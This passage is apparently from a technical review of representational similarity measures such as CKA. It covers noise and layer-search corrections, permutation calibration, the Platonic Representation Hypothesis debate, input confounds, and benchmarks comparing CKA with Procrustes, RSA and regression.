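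*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that every comparison between models and brains should also report how similar the animals are to each other. It proposes that a model passes for a given measure if its similarity to the animals is statistically indistinguishable from the animals' similarity to each other. On common tests of macaque IT, models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, but they fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex. These results come from predicting neural responses, so they don't carry over to CKA.

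This test needs more animals than many studies have. Two monkeys give only one between-animal score per area, which isn't enough to estimate how much such scores vary from pair to pair. With few animals, a model can also pass because the test is too weak to detect a difference.

A low score between animals may also mean that CKA is too strict, because real brains may differ by more than the rotations, rescalings and shifts that it ignores. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore finds the strictest kind of mapping that accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's. It then uses that kind of mapping in both directions to compare models with animals. This approach strongly aligned the same brain area across subjects while separating different areas.

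### Measurement noise

Noise adds to the loss from sampling. Suppose each neuron's noise is independent of every other neuron's and has the same variance as that neuron's signal. Each neuron's variance then doubles, so a self-pair contributes four times as much to the denominator, while pairs of different neurons still contribute the same on average. For two perfectly aligned populations with a g of 100, this lowers debiased CKA from 0.34 to 0.11 when 50 neurons are recorded from each, and from 0.91 to 0.71 when 1,000 are.

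Leaving out the self-pairs also removes this kind of noise, but not noise that neurons share, such as the effect of a change in alertness on a whole area. Shared noise inflates the denominator, and because two animals don't have it in common, it lowers the score between them. The split-electrode test can't detect this problem if both sets of electrodes record the same presentations, because the shared noise then counts as agreement.

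According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, the monkeys saw most images once but saw 100 of them 30 times each. Chun and colleagues calculated CKA between every two presentations of these 100 images. Because they used the same electrodes on both sides, self-pairs enter the numerator as well as the denominator, and the corrected estimator removes them from both. Responses in V1 and V4 were much more consistent from one presentation to the next than responses in IT. Noise may therefore explain some of the low similarity between the monkeys' IT responses.

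Feather and colleagues recommend correcting for such noise by dividing a similarity score by the square root of the product of two consistency scores. For CKA, each consistency score could be an animal's similarity to itself across presentations. With invented consistency scores of 0.9 in V1 and 0.5 in IT for both monkeys, the similarity scores between them would rise from 0.6 to 0.67 in V1 and from 0.3 to 0.6 in IT. In that case, noise would explain most of the gap between the two areas.

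Such corrections depend on good estimates of the noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines common ways to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given the noise in a recording. The paper studies models that predict brain responses, not CKA or RSA, and finds that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in different settings. For example, one method treats all variation between repeated presentations of a stimulus as noise, even if the animal's internal state has changed how strongly it responds. Dividing a model's score by a ceiling that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

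Researchers do not yet routinely correct CKA for noise and neuron sampling. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) adjusts its main scores for noise, but reports debiased linear CKA without noise normalisation as an additional check. Readers can still compare how the two sets of scores rank models on a given recording. The absolute CKA values are harder to interpret because they may differ between recordings due to noise or the number of recorded channels.

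## Chance baselines, layer search and the structure of the inputs

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated data, but only if researchers choose the two representations in advance. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which will usually be above zero by chance. A score can also be far above chance merely because both models received the same inputs, since similar inputs stay similar in almost any network.

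### How searching for the best layer pair inflates the score

A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 layer pairs. Even if the models have nothing in common, the 384 scores vary, and the best of them is above their average. Gröger and colleagues derived a limit on this excess for any number of pairs, M. Suppose chance scores have mean μ, and the probability that a given score exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), roughly as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ by t is then at most M times as large. This bound drops below 1 at t = σ√(2 ln M), and adding up the remaining probability gives

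expected maximum ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln M) + σ/√(2 ln M)

The limit also holds when the scores depend on one another, as they do in real networks, where neighbouring layers resemble each other.

For debiased CKA, σ is about √2/n. The table shows the expected best score for unrelated models if the chance scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Layer pairs searched | Standard deviations above the mean | Debiased CKA, n = 50 | Debiased CKA, n = 1,000 |
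|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

Layer search is therefore a real concern for a brain study with 50 stimuli, but it adds very little to a debiased score based on 1,000 inputs.

Biased CKA is more vulnerable because its null baseline differs from layer to layer. If the participation ratios of one model's layers range from 5 to 200 and those of an unrelated model range from 5 to 100, then with 1,000 inputs the baseline is 0.005 for the pair of layers with the lowest ratios and 0.14 for the pair with the highest. Searching for the maximum over all pairs will therefore give 0.14.

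### Calibration with shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to put the reported score through the same analysis with shuffled data. For a single pair of representations, X and Y, the procedure with 200 shuffles is as follows:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs in the correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, compute the score again, and repeat until there are 200 shuffled scores.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The threshold t is the 191st, so at most ten scores are above it.
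4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.15/0.55 = 0.27. A perfect score stays at 1.

If X and Y are unrelated, s is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores, so it lands in the top ten less than 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / 201, so it can't be lower than about 0.005.

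To calibrate a maximum over layers, we apply each of 200 shuffles to all the layers of the second model at once, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. We then compare the observed maximum with these 200 maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers, so the calibration accounts for 384 related pairs having fewer chances of a high score than 384 independent ones. If we instead calibrated each pair separately and then took the maximum, about 19 of 384 unrelated pairs would pass a 5% threshold by chance, and the search would select one of them.

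Gröger and colleagues tested this on pairs of simulated models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum stayed stable. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, this takes little compute because each shuffle only reorders an existing Gram matrix. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

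### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence was neighbour overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its null baseline for n inputs is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of features. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

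Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models and took the highest score over all layers for each of the 204 pairs. They then correlated the scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' ranking by language ability.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, before | After |
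|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 vision model. Results for video models were similar, with no trend in calibrated CKA and a clear trend in neighbour overlap for the larger models.

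Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, and propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis in which models converge only on which inputs are neighbours. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours. They also note that similarity has no true scale to check against, so their results show whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence but do not prove or disprove it. The guarantee on false positives requires inputs that are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, so if the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffles must preserve the grouping.

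All 204 pairs remained significantly similar after calibration, under both CKA and neighbour overlap, which is evidence that image and text models share some structure. Calibration removed much of the growth in CKA with language ability, but a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. With 1,024 inputs, chance scores typically differ from zero by about 0.001, so even the highest of a thousand should be far below 0.05. Subtracting such a small threshold can erase a trend only if the debiased scores hardly differed between models. That would fit the original work, where Huh and colleagues reported that CKA showed only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The correlation of 0.86 does not contradict this description, because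 a correlation can be high even when the rise is small.

### Replies to the reanalysis

The most direct objection concerns the maximum over layers. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of this maximum grows with the effective dimension of the representations, so calibration can penalise a model for a layer that has nothing to do with its best match. Suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.30 and a large one's is 0.35, both at layers with a chance level of 0.03. The large model also has a high-dimensional layer that reaches 0.20 by chance, while the small model's highest chance level is 0.05. The calibrated maxima are

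small model: (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.26

large model: (0.35 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.19

The order has reversed. If we calibrated only the best-matching layers, the scores would be 0.28 and 0.33, and the large model would still be ahead.

Shi and colleagues found something like this in the LLaMA-1 family of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

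The calibrated maximum can still serve as a significance test, because a search over layers does have a higher chance level when some layers have many dimensions. The problem comes from using it to rank models. Fixing the layers in advance is safer for ranking and avoids the search.

Bangachev and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues explain the effect of width with independent random matrices, while real representations are far from random. They suggest instead that wider models can store more features with less interference, so that similarities between inputs reflect shared attributes more accurately. Greater width would then make the models' representations more similar in a real sense. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the calibration doesn't rely on random matrices, since it shuffles the models' own representations.

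Researchers also disagree about whether local and global are the right categories. Neighbour overlap ignores exact distances, while CKA depends on them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs into one network. Two models' trees can share links even if the lengths of those links differ. After the same calibration, the share of common links still generally rose with model capability, which suggests that models converge globally, to some extent, on which inputs are related.

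Shi and colleagues doubt that this is global. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the image and text models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than chance predicts, but showed no established trend with model size.

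You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|ln r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. The trend flattened as τ decreased, for both neighbours and trees. However, the test quickly becomes strict as τ falls. A link whose length differs by 10% counts as 0.91 at τ = 1 but as less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, a setting they call "moderate". The experiment shows that models do not converge on nearly the same distances, which is a much stricter requirement than a high CKA.

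It is still a better test of distances than the one Gröger and colleagues used, RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth. As in the test on cubes of random points, Gram matrices at that bandwidth contain almost no information about distances. Their raw scores close to 1 and calibrated scores close to 0 therefore do little to support their claim that models disagree about how close neighbours are.

Neighbour overlap has problems too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that its trend with language ability weakens strongly when the test set grows from 1,024 pairs to a million and k stays at 10. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test measures agreement on much finer distinctions. When k grew in proportion to the test set, overlap stayed nearly stable.

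Given the dispute, the highest biased CKA score across all layers is weak evidence that larger models converge. Whether their overall geometry converges is still unsettled, because the answer changes with the choice of layers.

### Why random networks can score close to 1

Shuffling tests whether two representations have any correspondence. Even two untrained networks have some when they receive the same images, because both networks' activations depend on those images.

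A linear layer with random weights shows how strong the effect can be. Let X₀ be the centred matrix of inputs and W a random weight matrix with d output units. The layer's Gram matrix is X₀WWᵀX₀ᵀ. With many units, WWᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix is close to a multiple of X₀X₀ᵀ, the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. The same goes for another layer with different random weights. Working out the average sizes of the terms in CKA gives, for two such layers of width d,

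CKA ≈ d / (d + PR₀)

where PR₀ is the participation ratio of the inputs. If the inputs have a participation ratio of 10 and each layer has 1,000 units, the score is 0.99. Collecting more inputs doesn't lower it, and neither does debiasing, because the two layers really do arrange the inputs alike.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of ResNet-18 and compared their first layers on 20 images from CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.99 for this pair but only 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have much more in common. With only 20 images, the bias of the standard formula may have contributed to both scores, but it can't explain why similar inputs stay similar in the networks' representations.

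Row shuffling cannot detect this problem because it destroys both the similarity the networks learned and the similarity that comes from the images. A permutation test would easily find a significant similarity between the two random networks. It would be correct to reject the hypothesis of no relationship, but most researchers want to know whether training made two networks alike. For that, they need a baseline that keeps the images in order and removes the training, such as the CKA between untrained networks of the same design.

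Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero. For linear layers, the formula above predicts this only if the inputs have far more independent dimensions than the layers have units. Photographs usually fall far short of this condition, because most of their variance lies in a few broad patterns of brightness and colour.

Similarity inherited from the inputs could also explain why Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained, label-memorising and untrained networks, despite their very different filters. An early layer applies few transformations to the images, so its Gram matrix can stay close to that of the pixels whatever its filters look like. Davari and colleagues did not correct for input similarity, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the score it explains.

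### Regressing out the input similarities

Cui and colleagues' correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and K that of a layer. A regression finds the multiple of K₀ that fits K best,

b = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK₀ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ²

and the corrected matrix is K − bK₀. The same step is applied to the other network with its own value of b. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a true Gram matrix never has, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero and rescale the result. They then compute CKA as usual.

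In the four-input example, suppose the raw inputs contain only the feature x = (1, 1, −1, −1). Both networks keep x, but one adds y = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the other adds z = (1, −1, −1, 1). The CKA between [x, y] and [x, z] is 0.5. In both regressions b is 1, so subtracting K₀ leaves only the Gram matrices of y and z. Their CKA is 0, which means all of the original similarity came from the inputs.

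For the real networks, the correction lowered the score of the random pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the original and fine-tuned pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair now scores higher, as expected. Cui and colleagues then ran a larger test, using 50 pairs of random networks as a baseline. They checked how often a pair of trained networks, one trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and the other on CIFAR-10, scored significantly higher than the random pairs. Averaged over the network's eight blocks of layers, CKA detected 24% of the trained pairs and corrected CKA detected 50%. In the third and fourth blocks, CKA detected none of them and corrected CKA detected all of them. Beyond the fourth block, neither detected any.

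The correction matters most when a study compares scores across datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original model on text in its own language. They expected smaller changes, and so higher CKA scores, for languages closer to English, which made up the largest share of the original training data. The rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. The uncorrected scores were hard to compare because each language had its own test sentences, and therefore its own input similarities.

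The benefit was much smaller in a test that used one dataset for all the similarity scores, where the rank correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues expect the two versions to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks see the same data.

They also point out that the regression assumes the inputs contribute additively to K, which becomes less plausible in deeper layers. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the inputs improved detection in deep blocks, but it discards what the network had computed up to that point. Researchers should not remove the input similarities when these are part of what they want to compare, as in some neuroscience studies.

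### Stimuli that make different systems look alike

Regression can remove only the confounds that researchers measure. Two systems may respond to different stimulus properties that happen to be correlated in the test set. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

They imagined birds, dogs, bicycles and aeroplanes as points in a space with two stimulus features. One system computes similarity as a Gaussian function of the distance between two points, and the other computes it from the angle between them at the origin. They then correlated the two tables of similarities, a calculation close to CKA with a different kernel for each system.

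When the test set contained birds and bicycles, points that were close together also lay in similar directions, so the tables agreed closely. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. With dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer matched, and the correlation was low. Two categories can, for example, lie in the same direction from the origin but at different distances, so that only the distance-based system separates them. The systems were the same in both tests, so the change came entirely from the stimuli. The researchers call this a modulation effect.

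Neither row shuffling nor Cui and colleagues' regression reliably solves this. Shuffling the birds and bicycles would correctly show that the agreement is far above chance, but not whether a confound produced it. Regression on pixel similarities would miss a confound that pixels don't capture well, such as when the animals in a photo collection tend to be alive, furry and outdoors all at once. Dujmović and colleagues also found misleading scores with recordings from primate and human cortex, and argue that the nested categories in common image sets make such confounds likely.

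A high score in these cases correctly indicates that the two systems' representations have similar geometry, but it doesn't establish that the systems use the same features or computation. Researchers can test that inference by choosing stimuli that separate the candidate features, as the dogs and aeroplanes did, and checking whether the score stays high.

### Symmetric stimuli can make equivalent codes look different

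The structure of the inputs can also lower a CKA score. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies stimuli with a symmetry, such as an object that appears equally often at every angle. A network can represent these angles with neurons that each respond to a range of them, and shifting all of these ranges around the circle by the same amount doesn't affect how well the network does the task.

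Their simplest example has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If these directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at each of those angles activates only the neuron that prefers it. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each of the same stimuli activates two neurons equally. Neighbouring stimuli now share an active neuron, and their similarity rises from 0 to half of a stimulus's similarity with itself. A linear readout recovers the angle perfectly from either set of responses. Yet the CKA between the two sets is 0.82, because turning the preferred directions does not simply rotate the responses.

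The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Two networks had lower CKA the further apart their arrangements were on the circle (correlation −0.91). The position of a network's arrangement had no clear relation to its reconstruction error.

Having many neurons reduces the problem if each responds to a wide range of angles. In the idealised model, the variation shrinks with the square of the number of neurons. But training sometimes left only a few effective neurons. In one experiment, 15 neurons lined up in four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

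Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that regressing out the input similarities cannot remove this effect in general. In the four-neuron example, subtracting the best multiple of K₀ for the code turned by 45 degrees leaves the same value in every cell. Centring then sets every cell to zero, so the corrected CKA is undefined.

Whether the lower score is an error depends on the question. A neuroscientist who wants to know if single neurons respond to single stimuli would want to distinguish the two codes, and in some tasks it matters whether an object is upright or tilted. If the angle is irrelevant and the symmetry is known, one could compare the networks at every relative rotation of the stimuli and take the highest CKA. The shuffled scores would then need the same search, because this also selects a maximum.

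## What a high score guarantees and how CKA compares with other measures

Despite these failures, a high CKA limits how different two representations can be. It bounds the average disagreement between linear decoders applied to them. When the score is very close to 1, some rotation and rescaling maps one representation almost exactly onto the other. Other measures have different guarantees, and several studies have compared the measures on problems where the right answer is known.

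### Agreement between linear decoders

CKA's link to linear decoders with random targets is a special case of a general formula that also covers CCA. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams take a list of targets z, one per input, and choose the decoder's weights w to maximise

zᵀXw/n − ½ ( a‖Xw‖²/n + b‖w‖² )

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets. The constant a penalises large outputs, and b penalises large weights. In a neural circuit, a would represent the energy used by activity, and b the resources needed to maintain strong synapses.

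The best decoder projects z onto each principal component and multiplies the result by λ/(aλ + b), where λ is the component's variance. If a is 0, this factor is proportional to the variance, and the normalised average agreement between two systems is linear CKA. If b is 0, every component gets the same factor, and this agreement is CCA's mean squared correlation. For two components with variances of 100 and 1, CKA weights the larger one 100 times as heavily, while CCA weights them equally.

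Intermediate settings are also possible, such as a = 1 and b = 10, where the ratio is 10 to 1. GULP, a representation distance introduced in 2022, uses a = 1 and an adjustable b. In a test described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, GULP with a well-chosen b grouped ImageNet-trained models better than the other measures did.

A CKA score also determines how much the two decoders' outputs differ on average. If we scale both centred Gram matrices to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − CKA), which is also the mean squared difference between the decoders' outputs. The outputs typically differ by √0.02, or 14% of their usual size, at a CKA of 0.99, and by 45% at 0.9.

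This holds only on average. In the four-input example, x and [x, y] have a CKA of 0.71. Decoders on both systems can reproduce the target x, but the decoder on the first system outputs zero for the target y. Harvey and colleagues show that the decoders agree most and least on the targets given by the eigenvectors of (KL + LK)/2 with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, where K and L are the centred Gram matrices. The smallest eigenvalue can be negative, in which case the two outputs for that target point in partly opposite directions.

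The average also includes many unrealistic tasks. Real tasks usually give similar inputs similar targets, but here the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated, so an arbitrary split of the photographs counts as much as separating animals from vehicles. The framework allows a different distribution of tasks, but the result is then no longer standard CKA. Finally, the decoders are applied to the same inputs used to fit them, so a high score guarantees nothing about new inputs.

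### What near-perfect CKA implies for Procrustes and regression

Yamins and Nayebi prove a stronger guarantee in *Contravariance Theory*. They rescale one representation so that the two centred Gram matrices have the same Frobenius norm. As before, a CKA near 1 then means that the matrices are close. By a known matrix inequality, the squared distance between the representations after the best rotation is at most the nuclear norm of the difference between their Gram matrices. That nuclear norm is at most √r times the Frobenius norm of the difference, where r is the rank of the difference and can't exceed the total number of features in the two systems.

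Dividing by the total variance of the representation we want to reproduce gives

unexplained share of variance ≤ √( 2r(1 − CKA) / PR )

where PR is that representation's participation ratio. A linear regression could choose the same rotation and scale, so with a light enough penalty it does at least as well.

How much a high CKA guarantees depends on the number of dimensions. For two systems with ten features each and a participation ratio of 10, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees that the rotation explains at least 80% of the variance. For two layers of 768 units with the same participation ratio, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees nothing about how much variance the rotation explains, and the score would have to reach about 0.99997 to guarantee 90%.

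A high CKA score can leave almost as much variance unexplained as the bound allows. Suppose a representation has one component of variance 100 and a thousand of variance 1, and we delete the thousand small ones. CKA between the original and what remains is still 0.95, while normalised Bures similarity is 0.30. A regression from the remaining component can explain only 9% of the original's variance. That leaves 91% unexplained, and the bound in this case allows up to 92%.

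The proof applies only to linear CKA, not to CKA with a Gaussian kernel.

Harvey and colleagues show that a good Procrustes fit also limits the average difference between decoders. Consistent with this, Cloos and colleagues observed that datasets with high Procrustes scores also had high CKA. But the theorem leaves out CKA's division by the length of the Gram matrices, so Procrustes and CKA scores can still be far apart, as they were for the single outlier among 10,000 inputs.

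### A perfect regression with a CKA near zero

The reverse implication fails for regression. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with duplicated units, and the features x and y from the four-input example are enough to show how. Suppose one system has M copies of x and one copy of y, while the other has one copy of x and M copies of y. Each system contains both features, so a regression predicts either one perfectly from the other. The Gram matrices are Mxxᵀ + yyᵀ and xxᵀ + Myyᵀ, which gives

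CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 0.20 with ten copies and 0.02 with a hundred, and it approaches zero as M grows. The two networks can still compute exactly the same function, because the next layer can divide its weight for a feature among the copies.

Other measures give different results on the same example. With ten copies, normalised Bures similarity is 0.57, while CCA still gives two perfect correlations. The overlap between nearest neighbours is zero for any M above 1, because input 1 is closest to input 2 in the first system and to input 3 in the second.

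Recording from only part of a brain area can create the same problem. Suppose an area has 16 patches, each with its own equally strong and uncorrelated pattern of responses. Recordings from a single patch would have a CKA of 1/√16 = 0.25 with the whole area, no matter how many neurons they included. A regression from a complete model of the area could still predict those neurons perfectly.

A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task differently. Yamins and Nayebi propose a corrected score that counts each essential feature once. They prove that it equals 1 when two networks match linearly at adjacent layers and meet other conditions, including that the task uses the units in question. Using the corrected score requires knowing which features are essential. They also leave open whether real brains and trained networks are as free of redundancy as their wider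 theory assumes.

### The ReSi benchmark

The theorems do not establish how often such cases occur in practice. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on trained networks whose relationships they knew or could control. The benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, includes 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The language models were BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2.

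Two of the six tests compare networks trained from different seeds. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs whose accuracy or predictions differ more. Three tests group networks by their training data, which varies in how many labels were random, how reliably an artificial cue indicated the correct label, or how heavily the researchers altered the examples. The measure should rate networks as more similar within a group than between groups. In the last test, similarity should fall as layers get further apart.

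The table gives results for BERT on movie reviews and the image classifier ResNet18 on photographs. The scores for random labels, artificial cues and altered examples measure how well similarity separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation. The other scores are rank correlations.

| Test | BERT, CKA | BERT, Procrustes | ResNet18, CKA | ResNet18, Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
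| Different predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Artificial cues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered examples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

CKA did better than Procrustes on most of these, but neither tracked the accuracy gaps between BERT models. CKA was also poor at identifying which BERT models had learned to rely on the artificial cue. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap, scored 0.64 on that test.

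Klabunde and colleagues then ranked the 24 measures within each domain, across all tests, datasets and architectures. The table shows some of these ranks.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 13 | 10 |
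| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |

CKA ranked first in the benchmark only for language. Distance correlation, a close relative of CKA, was more consistent. It compares centred tables of ordinary distances, and using squared distances instead would give linear CKA. An outlier's weight in distance correlation therefore grows with the square of its distance, rather than with the fourth power as in linear CKA. This may be one reason distance correlation was more consistent, but the benchmark did not test this.

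The ranks depend on choices that have little to do with the measures. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first normalise the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on BERT's random-label test. The benchmark also used only the last hidden layer in every test except the one on layer distance, and all the networks were classifiers. A measure that ranks first on small language models trained to classify text may not rank first on much larger models that generate text.

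### Accuracy as the yardstick

Besides their deletion test, Ding and colleagues measured how well CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA track other differences in accuracy. In each test, they took the most accurate network or layer as a reference and correlated every other representation's distance from it with the gap in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
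|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's layer and seed | Question-answering probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| BERT's layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
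| Image classifier's layer and seed | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Image classifier's layer and seed | House-number probe | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| Image classifier's seed | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for images because the layers had more features than there were images.

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was never far behind the best measure. Its correlation averaged 0.58 over all the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA. That lead comes almost entirely from the deletion test, without which both average 0.52. CKA was slightly better when the layer varied and clearly worse on the misleading sentence pairs.

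No measure predicted well which networks would fail on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images. These are the differences people most need to know about before relying on a network, and finding them required testing accuracy directly.

### Identifying a known network

Neuroscientists often want to know which of several models works most like a brain area. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung tested whether similarity scores can identify that model. They used a known artificial network in place of the brain, sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, and compared them with six candidate networks using 3,200 images of synthetic objects. One candidate always had the same architecture as the known network, but in most cases it had started from different random weights.

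CKA gave the highest score to the right architecture for every target, while linear regression gave it to the wrong one for several layers. For example, linear regression matched some layers of ResNet18 best with CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area might have concluded that the area has recurrent connections.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found a similar problem when comparing models by how well they predict behaviour. They simulated human responses with one network and used a linear map to fit each candidate network to those responses. The best-fitting candidate was often not the network that produced the data. A flexible map can make up for differences between models that a stricter comparison would detect.

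CKA succeeded under favourable conditions, with noiseless responses and the true architecture among the candidates. Even so, some wrong candidates scored nearly as high as the right one. The gap between them was larger when Han and colleagues used all of the target's units instead of 3,000.

Both CKA and regression separated the candidates less well with images of texture and noise than with more natural images. For CKA, this may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images and Han and colleagues used the standard, biased formula. With 3,000 independent features on each side, unrelated data would score 0.50 on 3,000 images but 0.96 on 135, which leaves much less room for differences between candidates.

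A harder test compared each target network with 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers, leaving out the target's own architecture. The aim was to identify only whether the target used convolution or attention, the main operation in Transformers. Across three target networks, CKA showed no significant difference between the two groups in 15 layers, and regression showed none in 10. So although CKA was better than regression at identifying a specific architecture, it was no better at identifying a general design principle.

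*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer separation between model families. Wu and colleagues grouped 35 image models into families by architecture and training method. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the difference by the typical spread of the scores. The result was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for linear CKA and 3.59 for soft matching, which pairs up individual units. Linear regression separated the families less well. Wu and colleagues treated hybrid designs such as Swin as separate families, while Han and colleagues counted Swin as a Transformer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

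The choice of measure can also matter less than the choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all showed that pretrained models had an advantage over simple spectral features, and the size of the advantage was roughly the same. It was 0.0545 when measured with RSA, but replacing the vowels with a different set of the same size shifted it by 0.146 on average.

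### What each measure ignores and weights

The differences between these results largely follow from what each measure treats as irrelevant and how it weights the rest.

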